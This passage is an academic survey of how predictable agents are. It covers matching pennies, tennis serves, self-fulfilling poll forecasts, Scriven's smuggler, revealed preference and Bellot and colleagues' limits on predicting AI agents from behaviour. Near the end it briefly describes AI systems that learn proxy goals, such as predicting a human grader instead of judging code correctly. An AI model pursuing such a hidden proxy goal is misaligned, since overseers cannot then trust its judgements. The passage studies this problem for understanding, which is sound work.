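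Such agents can exist without contradiction when they play against each other, unlike perfectly rational players who know everything that follows from their beliefs. But someone who knew only that both players met the criterion could forecast hardly anything about their play, because the criterion excludes very little behaviour in games. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of these agents can settle into almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee with a single fixed move. In matching pennies, a fixed move guarantees nothing, so Ann could win 99 days in 100. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of such agents' moves converge to mixed equilibria.

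### Tennis serves

Professional tennis resembles matching pennies. A player usually serves to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. Unlike Foster and Young's players, professionals often know a good deal about each other's strengths. Walker and Wooders used this illustrative game, in which the numbers are the server's chances of winning the point:

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
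|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, and the server then wins 65% of points serving to either side. Nobody can observe which way receivers lean, but researchers can check whether serves to the two sides win equally often. Equilibrium in this model also requires each serve to be independent of earlier ones.

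In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Walker and Wooders used 3,026 first serves from ten important matches to test the predictions that servers win equally often serving left and right, and that they choose between the two at random. They divided the serves into 40 groups by match, server and side of the court. The difference between the two win rates was statistically significant in only one group, and chance alone would produce about two such groups. Overall, servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. But they switched between left and right too often for their choices to be random.

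People in an earlier laboratory experiment, who each played a simple card game 105 times, did much worse on the same tests. For 10 of the 50 people, win rates differed significantly between cards. But the tennis test was not very sensitive. If all the receivers in the illustrative game had leaned left only half the time, serves to the left would have won 68.5% of points and serves to the right 61%. A test on 40 such groups would have detected this only 58% of the time.

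Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used a far larger sample of 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches, recorded by a ball-tracking system. Men's win rates matched equilibrium closely. On first serves from the right-hand side of the court, for instance, they won 65.0% of points serving left and 64.7% serving right. Women's win rates matched it less well. The researchers could clearly reject equal win rates when the receiver ranked below the median woman in the sample, but not when she ranked above it.

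Both men and women switched sides too often. The average correlation between one first serve and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. Gauriot and colleagues calculate that, after serving right, a player who uses both sides equally has a 0.418 probability of serving right again if male and 0.341 if female. These figures seem too low, because the calculation assumes even odds after a serve to the left, which would make the player serve right less than half the time overall. The correlations imply probabilities of about 0.457 and 0.425. An observer who always bet on a switch would be right about 54% of the time for men and 58% for women. Higher-ranked men switched less excessively, but rank made no clear difference among women.

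Equilibrium play can also be fairly predictable, since the odds need not be even. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, report how Rafael Nadal directed his first serves against two rivals, this time counting serves aimed at the receiver's body separately:

| Receiver | Left | Body | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Federer | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| Novak Djokovic | 40% | 28% | 32% |

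An observer who always forecast a serve to the left would have been right two times in three against Federer, but only two times in five against Djokovic.

Anderson and colleagues dispute that the best players are in equilibrium. Their model lets a serve's chance of winning the point depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went, since repeating a serve may make it easier to hit or to return. With this model, they rejected equal win rates for most of the elite servers they studied. They also showed that correlation between serves is not by itself evidence against equilibrium, because a server whose chances depend on the previous serve has a reason to consider it when choosing the next one.

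Anderson and colleagues estimate that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always choosing the serve with the best prospects, if Djokovic had kept receiving as before. They do not recommend this strategy, because it prescribes a definite serve in each situation and receivers would eventually learn it. They also calculated mixed strategies that receivers would find harder to detect, and these still improved the servers' chances significantly.

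## People who know or can work out the prediction

The players in Foster and Young's game had to guess each other's forecasts from past moves, but voters can read a pollster's forecast in a newspaper, and some may vote differently because of it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people do, and that accurate economic forecasting was therefore impossible.

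In 1954, Simon and, separately, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this conclusion does not follow, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in the forecast.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Polls can move voters towards the leading candidate, which is the bandwagon effect, or towards the trailing one, which is the underdog effect. Suppose 52% of voters would support a candidate if the pollster published nothing, and that an underdog effect changes the result to

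A = 0.52 − 0.2(P − 0.5)

Here P is the candidate's vote share in the published forecast and A is the actual share. If the pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 51.6%. Publishing 51.6% instead would give the candidate 51.68%. To find a forecast that comes true, the pollster sets A equal to P and solves the equation, which gives about 51.67%.

Such a forecast exists whenever the result changes continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why. If the pollster forecasts 0%, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the pollster forecasts 100%, it can't be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because this difference never jumps, it must be zero somewhere along the way. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is more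 general and covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

Rochberg's *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967) quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's summary of their result. They thought the conditions for a correct public forecast normally hold, but they assumed the forecaster could already make a correct private one. A pollster who wrongly believes the candidate would get 55% without a forecast will also calculate the wrong figure to publish.

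The correction may be small in practice. In the example it is a third of a percentage point, much less than the sampling error of an ordinary poll. Rochberg cites a review from the 1960s that found no evidence that polls and early broadcasts of results had a large net effect on elections, though it could not rule out small effects. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues write in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers still disagree about how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are.

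### Responses that jump

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) pointed out that voters' response to a forecast may well jump at 50%, because the forecast winner changes there. He imagined supporters who desert a candidate as soon as the forecast shows that candidate winning. Suppose the candidate gets 52% after any forecast below 50%, and 48% after any forecast of 50% or more. Every forecast then gets the winner wrong, and even the best one misses the candidate's share by two percentage points.

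A jump doesn't always cause this problem. If the deserters are only 1% of voters, the candidate's share falls from 52% to 51%, and a forecast of 51% comes true. A jump upwards doesn't cause the problem either, although Scriven thought that a bandwagon effect could be as troublesome as an underdog effect. If a forecast of victory raises the candidate's share from 48% to 52%, forecasts of 48% and 52% both come true. The result is then harder for an outside observer to predict, because it depends on which forecast the pollster publishes.

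Critics also attacked the use of continuous quantities. In 1982, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon could not validly use them here because vote counts are whole numbers. The astronomer John Barrow repeated the point in a 1998 letter, writing that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to choices.

The objection is right that an exactly correct forecast does not always exist, as a committee of three shows. One member always votes for a proposal and another always votes against it. The third votes for it if the forecast is 0 or 1 votes in favour, and against it if the forecast is 2 or 3. A forecast of 0 or 1 then produces 2 votes, and a forecast of 2 or 3 produces 1, so no forecast comes true. But forecasts of 1 and 2 are each wrong by only one vote. In an election with a million voters, if changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast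 must be correct to within one vote. An error that small hardly matters to a pollster who publishes percentages.

Aubert also argued that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society, and that the proof was unnecessary because published election forecasts had already come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) similarly holds that the real burden of Simon's argument is not mathematical. Simon replied in the same issue of the journal and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The critics are right that the theorem can't show whether voters' response is continuous, since that depends on the voters. But past successes don't make the theorem unnecessary, because a correct forecast in one election doesn't show that one exists for the next.

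Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets where people trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Finding the right forecast

A correct forecast can exist even if the forecaster can't find it. Suppose a pollster covers a series of similar elections, doesn't know how voters respond, and publishes each result as the forecast for the next election. The table compares the response of 0.2 in the formula above with a much stronger response of 1.5.

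| Election | Forecast, response of 0.2 | Result | Forecast, response of 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 51.7% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 56.9% |

When the response is weak, the pollster soon reaches the correct forecast. When it is strong, each correction makes the next error larger, even though a forecast of 50.8% would have come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for machine-learning models that a company keeps refitting to new data. Under certain conditions, the process settles if people respond weakly enough to the model.

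A pollster who knew the formula could solve the equation immediately, but this requires a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast. If voters only half-believe it and so respond half as strongly, the correct figure in the example is 51.8% instead of 51.7%. The difference would be larger if voters responded more strongly.

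Palacio-Vera finds that this knowledge matters less when many people prefer to do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road. If they revise their expectations after each mistake, their behaviour can settle down regardless of what the forecaster publishes. The forecaster's credibility matters most when everyone wants to do what everyone else does, as in a bank run. If everyone believes a forecast in that case, it can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible.

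*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can learn to make calibrated forecasts without knowing how people respond to them, even if a small change in the forecast can make the response jump. Forecasts are calibrated if they match the results on average, including among occasions with similar forecasts. The method chooses forecasts partly at random. In the election where the candidate's share jumps from 52% to 48%, for example, the pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49.99% or 50%. The result would be 52% half the time and 48% the other half, so forecasts of about 50% would be right on average.

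But each of these forecasts is wrong by two percentage points, and someone who reads only "about 50%" learns nothing about who will win. A test that treated 49.99% and 50% as completely different forecasts would also reveal the error.

Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts can be the least accurate ones available. Suppose depositors believe whatever a forecaster says about a bank, so that the probability of a run equals the published probability. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate whether a run will happen. A forecast of 0% is also calibrated, and it is right every time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call gaining accuracy by influencing the outcome "steering", as opposed to "learning". The forecaster's perfect record would come from power over depositors and might not reflect any understanding of banks.

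### Scriven's argument

The voters in these examples want to influence an election, and any error in the forecast is a side effect. Scriven considered people whose main aim is to make the forecast wrong. Such people can falsify a forecast they hear in advance. The usual remedy is to keep it secret, but Scriven argued that this doesn't help if they can work out the forecast themselves.

Consider a smuggler who can take a coast road or a mountain road, and a customs officer who can watch only one of them. Scriven's argument has three conditions:

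- The smuggler chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take either.
- Evading the officer's prediction matters more to the smuggler than any other difference between the options. If the coast road saves €300 in fuel and evading the officer is worth €5,000, this condition holds. If the coast road saved €6,000, the smuggler would take it even with the officer waiting there.
- The smuggler knows all the information the officer is using and can work out what it implies before having to choose.

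Suppose the officer's information correctly implies that the smuggler will take the coast road. The smuggler can work this out, knows that the officer will be there, and takes the mountain road instead. This contradicts the assumption that the prediction was correct. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

The officer can't solve this problem by anticipating this reasoning and reversing the prediction, because the smuggler works out the officer's final prediction however many reversals led to it. Learning more about the smuggler doesn't help either, as long as the smuggler knows everything the officer has learned.

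A smuggler could also toss a coin, and the officer would then be right only half the time. If the officer always reached a definite prediction, the smuggler would do better to work it out and avoid the officer every time. But an officer who can't reach a prediction has to guess, and the smuggler can't work out a guess. Scriven accepted that in many cases the smuggler's choice is then only about as unpredictable as a coin toss.

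He also conceded that vaguer predictions are still possible. The officer can be certain that the smuggler will take one of the available roads and, if there are a hundred, fairly confident that it won't be the hundredth. Scriven's theorem rules out high confidence only in highly specific predictions.

This concession depends on which predictions the smuggler wants to falsify. A smuggler who knew that an officer had excluded the hundredth road could take it out of spite. But if a hundred officers each excluded a different road, the smuggler could prove only one of them wrong. Over a long series of trips, probability forecasts are no safer than point predictions. Scriven noted that if a predictor concludes that someone will choose certain options 30% of the time, that person can choose them 70% of the time.

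### Whether both sides can finish their calculations

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson argue that Scriven overlooked how much calculation each side has to do. If the officer didn't have enough computing time to finish the prediction, the failure shows only that this officer was too slow, not that the smuggler is unpredictable in principle. The smuggler also needs enough time to repeat the officer's calculation.

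The amount of calculation the officer needs to predict the smuggler depends on how much the smuggler does, and vice versa. The officer has to work through the smuggler's reasoning, which includes the smuggler's attempt to work through the officer's. If each side needs 100 more steps of calculation than the other uses, and each uses all the steps it has, at most one can predict the other.

| Officer's steps | Smuggler's steps | Who finishes | What happens |
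|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,000 | the officer | the officer predicts the right road |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | the smuggler | the officer has no prediction and must guess |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | neither | both must guess |

No pair of numbers lets both sides finish, because each number would have to be at least 100 larger than the other. Scriven's argument depends on the assumption that such a pair exists. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. They compare the situation with an arms race, in which there may be no pair of arsenals that makes both countries feel secure.

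If each side instead needed only 100 steps plus half the number the other uses, both could finish in 200 steps. But then the officer would have correctly deduced a choice that the smuggler did not make, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson therefore treat Scriven's argument as a proof that the Compatibility Premise is false.

Without that premise, only a weaker conclusion follows. For any given smuggler, some possible officer has enough computing time to predict the choice, and for any given officer, some possible smuggler has enough to evade the prediction, unless the officer makes a lucky guess. Scriven wanted to show that some possible smuggler could evade every possible officer, but this doesn't follow, just as it doesn't follow from every number having a larger one that some number is larger than all the others.

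Scriven's argument is not rescued by giving the smuggler unlimited computing time and letting him put off the choice until he finishes calculating. No limited officer could predict this smuggler, but if a smuggler can be unlimited, so can an officer, and when two unlimited calculators face each other, neither ever finishes. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle, and it would also break Scriven's own condition that the smuggler must finish before having to choose.

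Their reply fits boundedly rational agents well, because all such agents have limited computing time. Whether a contrary person is predictable depends on who is predicting them. Someone who can easily evade a rival's predictions may still be predictable to a forecaster with more computing power.

### The paradox of predictability

Lewis and Richardson's reply applies when the agent has to work out the prediction. An agent that is told the prediction has almost nothing to calculate. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a device with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light it will turn on, and it turns on the other one.

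Suppose the universe is deterministic, so that its state at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. An intelligence that knew the state and the laws, and could calculate without limit, should be able to predict which light will come on. But if it has to enter its prediction into the device, the prediction will be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

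Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, remove the race between calculators by requiring the predictor to write down its prediction at a fixed time before the agent acts. They then describe the predictor's task with an equation of the same form as the pollster's. If the agent's action is some function f of the prediction P, a correct prediction has to satisfy P = f(P). Whether it can do so depends on how the agent responds:

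| How the device responds to a revealed prediction | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|
| turns on the light that the prediction names | red and green |
| turns on red whatever the prediction is | red |
| turns on the other light | none |
| turns on red with probability 1 − p when the predicted probability of red is p | a 50% chance of red |

The contrary device in the third row has no correct prediction because the predictor can only name red or green, with no value in between. In the last row, the predictor can name any probability and the device responds continuously, so a correct prediction exists, as Simon's argument implies. If the device instead turned on red whenever the predicted probability of red was below 50%, and green otherwise, its response would jump at 50% and no correct prediction would exist.

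Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven drew the wrong conclusion about determinism. Suppose the predictor always writes "red" when it can't find a correct answer. The device then turns on the green light, and anyone who knows how both work, including the predictor, can deduce this in advance. Contrary to Scriven, the available information therefore implies a true prediction, but the predictor can't write that prediction down without making it false.

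Rummens and Cuypers distinguish between a predictor inside the universe and an imaginary one outside it. The outside predictor's conclusion has no physical effects, so nothing in the universe can react to it. A predictor inside the universe may disturb what it predicts and so make the prediction wrong, though an astronomer calculating Jupiter's orbit disturbs it far too little to matter. They conclude that determinism guarantees predictability only for a predictor outside the universe.

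Rummens and Cuypers also argue that computing speed is irrelevant to the paradox, and they criticise Lewis and Richardson for thinking otherwise. This is correct for revealed predictions, but in Scriven's original case the smuggler has to reconstruct a hidden prediction, so Lewis and Richardson's objection still applies. Rummens and Cuypers grant that a predictor with much greater computing power could win such a contest, but add that one can imagine a faster opponent for any limited predictor, which Lewis and Richardson had also accepted.

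### Explanations of the paradox

No predictor can be right about a contrary device that receives its prediction and works properly. This follows from logic, but philosophers disagree about whether it needs further explanation and what that explanation would be. Dorst thinks we should look for one, because it seems strange that a device in the future could stop someone from knowing the laws and the state of the universe now.

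One possible explanation is that nobody can measure the state of the universe precisely enough. Small errors grow quickly in unstable systems, as they did in the chaotic version of the crowded bar. In *Explaining the Unpredictable*, Suppes (1985) argued that instability can make both physical events and human choices impossible to predict but easy to explain afterwards, as when a golf ball bounces off a branch into the hole.

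Dorst replies that instability can't be the whole explanation, because errors take time to grow. Someone could build a contrary device that acts soon after the prediction and turns on the same light for any lever position within a wide range. A predictor with imperfect measurements could calculate exactly what such a device would do, but the prediction would still be wrong if the predictor revealed it.

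The philosopher Jenann Ismael has offered two other explanations. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks readers to imagine doing the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, and argues that this freedom is compatible with deterministic laws. According to Dorst, her explanation then relied on the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens. Ismael compared a law to the fact that *Hamlet* is a tragedy, which depends on how the play ends. On this view, the laws depend partly on what the device will do, so nobody inside the universe can be sure of knowing all the laws before the device acts. In 2019, Ismael proposed instead that certain facts about the initial conditions are unknowable. Dorst defends the earlier explanation.

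The philosopher Victor Gijsbers attributed the paradox to undecidability, meaning that no procedure can settle the question. The standard example is Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether other programs will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could write another that used it to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that Gijsbers constructed a valid case of this kind, but denies that all cases are like it. For example, when the predictor writes "red" by default and the device turns on green, every step is easy to work out.

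*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox shows nothing about determinism or the predictability of deterministic systems. This seems right about predictability from outside, which Rummens and Cuypers also accept, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to reveal the forecast. The forecaster's failure doesn't show that the agent has free will either, since, as Rummens and Cuypers point out, a simple machine can defeat a revealed prediction. They add that someone who helps a neighbour fix a shed is no less free because a friend predicted it.

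### Predictions kept secret

Scriven wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." If a forecaster can work out what a contrary person will do, and that person can't imitate the forecaster, the forecaster can seal the prediction in an envelope and open it afterwards. The predictor that wrote "red" can also keep the correct answer, green, in its memory. Rummens notes that such a prediction is a physical event and still correct, so a prediction doesn't fail just because it is physical. But the predictor can't reveal it to the device without changing the outcome.

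Rummens points out that a predictor who acts on a secret prediction while dealing with the person it concerns risks giving it away. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver can tell, without being told, that the insurer expects another accident, and may start to drive more carefully.

The customs officer faces the same problem. Suppose the smuggler believes that the officer knows only about past trips, all of them by the coast road, and so expects the officer to be on the coast and plans to take the mountain road. An informer tells the officer about this reasoning, and the officer waits in the mountains. Under Scriven's theorem, this prediction can succeed because the smuggler is wrong about what the officer knows. But a smuggler who is stopped in the mountains has reason to suspect an informer, and may choose the road by coin toss on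 future trips. Scriven therefore advised predictors with secret information not to use it until they could gain a great deal from a single success.

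## An agent observed in one environment and moved to another

Even if a forecaster keeps a prediction secret, they may have observed the agent only under conditions that are about to change. The three firms that all charged 60 before a tax reacted to it differently, so agents with identical records can choose differently when conditions change. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much a record of past choices can rule out if the agent chooses consistently.

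### What past purchases exclude

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson argued that a shopper who buys one combination of goods when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first. If the shopper's preferences are stable, other purchases should not reveal the opposite preference. In 1950, the economist Hendrik Houthakker extended this to chains of preferences, so that a shopper who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, note that both men assumed an economist could see what the shopper would buy at every possible price.

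Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, needs only a finite list of prices and purchases. If the shopper always has a use for more money, some utility function makes every purchase on the list the best one the shopper could afford exactly when the list contains no contradiction. The list contains a contradiction if one purchase is revealed preferred to another, directly or through a chain, but the shopper made the second purchase when the first would have cost less.

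The theorem also limits future purchases. Suppose a shopper spends everything on bread and cloth, and an observer has seen the first two weeks in this table:

| Week | Price of bread | Price of cloth | Bread bought | Cloth bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 50 | 130 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 40 | 130 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | 100 |

The shopper won't buy 20 units of bread and 80 of cloth in week 3. That combination would have cost 120 in week 1, when the shopper spent 130 on something else, revealing a preference for the week 1 purchase. But the week 1 purchase would cost only 90 in week 3, so buying the new combination then would reveal the opposite preference. The same reasoning rules out any purchase with 30 units of bread or fewer, and a similar comparison with the week 2 purchase rules out 70 or more. Any amount in between fits some utility function, so the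 observer can't predict the exact purchase.

Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that more observations can only narrow the range. For example, if the shopper had also once bought 50 units of bread at a price of 3 and 45 of cloth at a price of 2, the lower limit would rise from 30 to 40.

Past purchases may also rule out none of the new options. If the shopper had only 80 to spend in week 3, neither earlier purchase would be affordable, so the new purchase couldn't reveal a preference over either of them. If the shopper had 200, every way of spending it would have been too expensive in the earlier weeks, so the earlier purchases couldn't reveal a preference over the new one. The record restricts the new choice only if the shopper can now afford at least one earlier purchase and could have afforded some of the new options in an earlier week.

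### Causal models and interventions

A doctor choosing a treatment has to predict its effects, so predicting the doctor's choice requires knowing their beliefs as well as their preferences. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an agent has an internal model of the world and takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.

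The model is causal, which means that it consists of mechanisms that each determine one variable from other variables and unobserved factors. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that an intervention replaces one variable's usual mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a patient's blood pressure normally depends on things like fitness and diet. A drug that holds it at a fixed level replaces that mechanism but doesn't change how blood pressure affects recovery. Patients who naturally have this blood pressure may still differ from patients who need the drug to reach it, so a treatment that works for the first group may fail for the second.

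Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each action leads to in the environment where the observer watches it. Many internal models may be consistent with those beliefs. The agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action because it is not the best under any of these models. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action but one. If there are only two actions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

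### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximize the number of patients who recover. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels, also numbered 0 and 1, and belong to one of five equally common types. The observer can't see a patient's type, only how often each treatment works at each blood pressure level. A second drug will now fix every patient's blood pressure at level 1.

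The table compares two internal models that the AI might have, called A and B here.

| Patient type | Usual level | Treatment 0, no drug | Treatment 1, no drug | Treatment 0 with drug, model A | Treatment 1 with drug, model A | Treatment 0 with drug, model B | Treatment 1 with drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| 2 | 0 | fails | works | fails | fails | works | fails |
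| 3 | 0 | works | fails | fails | works | works | fails |
| 4 | 1 | works | works | works | works | works | works |
| 5 | 0 | fails | fails | fails | works | works | fails |
| Success rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Without the drug, the models agree about every patient, so an AI with either model would choose treatment 1. The observer couldn't learn which model the AI has, however long they watched it. With the drug, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, but one with model B would switch to treatment 0, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

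The record does limit how much worse one treatment can be than the other with the drug. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who are already at level 1. Treatment 1 works for both, so its success rate with the drug must be at least 40%. Treatment 0 fails for type 1, so its success rate can't exceed 80%. Treatment 1 can therefore be at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. By the same reasoning, treatment 0 can be at most 80 points worse than treatment 1.

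### When the observer can exclude an action

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. An observer can exclude an action if, and only if, the lowest expected utility that some other action could have is above the highest that this action could have. In the medical example, the observer can exclude treatment b in favour of treatment a if

P(level 1 and a works) > P(level 1 and b works) + P(level 0)

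All these probabilities refer to patients without the drug. The left side is the success rate of treatment a if it fails for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes. The right side is the success rate of treatment b if it works for all of them. If the condition fails for every treatment a, then b is the best choice under some model consistent with the record.

Ruling out a treatment is easier when the new conditions were already common. At level 1, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half. If these rates stayed the same but 70% of patients were naturally at level 1, treatment 1 would succeed at least 70% of the time with the drug. Treatment 0 would succeed at most 65% of the time (35% + 30%), so the observer could predict treatment 1. The observer can make this prediction whenever more than two thirds of patients are naturally at level 1.

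A third treatment shows the difference between weak and strong predictability. Suppose it never works at level 1, and 60% of patients are naturally at that level. With the drug, its success rate can't exceed 40%, while treatment 1 succeeds at least 60% of the time, so the observer can exclude the third treatment. But treatment 0 could reach 70%, so the observer still can't choose between treatments 0 and 1.

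Watching the agent in several environments can help. If a hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet, a record from a ward that already fixes diet gives limits at least as tight as a record from ordinary patients. If everyone knows only that blood pressure will change, no record lets the observer rule anything out. Knowing more about the change narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues consider a hospital where 90% of patients are at level 1 instead of 40%. Among those patients, treatment 1 could be at most about 56 points worse than treatment 0, but this doesn't rule out either treatment.

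### Agents that miss small differences

A boundedly rational agent may not notice that one option is slightly better than another. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the agent reliably rejects an option only if another option's expected utility is higher by more than some threshold. This means an observer can rule out an action only if some alternative beats it by more than the threshold under every model consistent with the record.

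When 70% of patients are naturally at level 1, treatment 1 is certain to be at least 5 points better than treatment 0. The observer can then predict an exact maximiser, but not an agent with a threshold of 10 points. To predict that agent, the observer would need more than 73% of patients to be at level 1. The observer could not predict an agent with a threshold of 25 points even in the original environment, where the treatments differ by only 20 points.

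The idea comes from the economist Pawel Dziewulski's work on revealed preference, and it also weakens forecasts of what shoppers will buy. Suppose the shopper in the earlier example reliably prefers a purchase only to alternatives that cost at least 5% less. The observer could then rule out only bread purchases of 23.5 units or less and 76.5 units or more, instead of 30 or less and 70 or more. If the alternatives had to cost at least 15% less, the observer could rule out nothing, because the earlier purchases would cost only 10% less than the shopper's budget in week 3.

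A threshold doesn't describe every limited agent. A satisficer, for example, may accept the first treatment that meets its aspiration level, even if another is much better. An observer who knows the aspiration level can compare the same ranges with it. Suppose the satisficer aspires to a success rate of 68%, and 70% of patients are naturally at level 1. Treatment 1 is certain to reach 68% and treatment 0 is certain to fall short, so the observer can predict treatment 1 despite the narrow gap between them.

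### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem requires the agent to have correct beliefs about the observed environment. This is plausible for an agent that has trained there for a long time and tried every action, but less so for a person with a few months' experience. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent whose beliefs may be slightly wrong. If its probabilities for each treatment's results can be off by up to 10 points in total, they estimate from random samples that treatment 1 could appear up to 55 points worse than treatment 0, compared with 40 when its beliefs are correct. The exact limit is 60 points, because treatment 1's lowest rate can fall by 10 points while treatment 0's highest rate rises by 10.

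The observer also needs data on actions the agent rarely takes. A competent AI that always gave treatment 1 would leave no record of how treatment 0 works, so the observer would need another source, such as a clinical trial. Bellot and colleagues assume unlimited data. They also assume there are no feedback loops, so their results may be unreliable where, for example, recovery and blood pressure affect each other.

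The assumption that the observer knows the agent's goal may be the most doubtful. Suppose the AI has learned to aim for its own idea of health, and at least 90% of patients who recover by the doctors' measure are also healthy by the AI's. Treatment 1 could then appear up to 64 points worse than treatment 0 by the AI's measure. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, they can't rule anything out from the record.

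*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of this problem. Suppose developers train an AI to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's judgements, all of which are accurate. The AI could learn to identify correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both goals produce the same answers in training, but different answers when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice.

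An agent may also fail to reach its goal because its beliefs are wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore assesses behaviour against both the agent's internal beliefs and the true state of its environment.

### What the agent's internal model would add

An observer who knew that the AI had model A would know that it expects success rates of 80% and 20% with the drug. If the AI's threshold is below 60 points, the observer can predict treatment 1. If the AI follows the logit rule with λ = 5, the observer can't be certain, because the AI would choose treatment 0 about once in twenty decisions.

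An observer can infer an agent's internal model from its behaviour in enough different environments. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. *Math for AI safety* describes how to recover the model from such an agent's choices when its utility is known. One method is to vary the odds until the agent changes its choice. Suppose the AI learns that a share q of its patients will recover only with treatment 0, while the rest will take the drug. With model A, it switches to treatment 0 when q passes 37.5%, so the observer can infer that it expects a 60-point difference between the treatments. But this requires watching the AI choose for patients on the drug, and those choices are what the observer wanted to forecast.

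A model can also fit the agent's behaviour and still be wrong. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent is not competent enough across a range of goals, an observer can construct a model that explains its behaviour but misrepresents how the environment works. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that an observer can attribute a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts entirely at random.

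Another option is to ask the agent what it believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the answers help predict decisions. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models answered 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, and predicted the other answers from that estimate.

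For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the link between belief and decision in two areas and tested it in the third. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, especially in new areas. These models often acted only at a higher probability when the question described the action as a bet.

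Beliefs also varied between runs of the same model. In a test of two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. An observer who asks one copy for its belief may therefore mispredict another copy.

These results suggest that it would help to ask the medical AI how well each treatment works with the drug. They don't show that an observer could infer this from the AI's beliefs about ordinary patients, because Smolin and Wilder always predicted decisions from other answers about the same case. They also tested only single decisions, not longer tasks in which one action affects the next.

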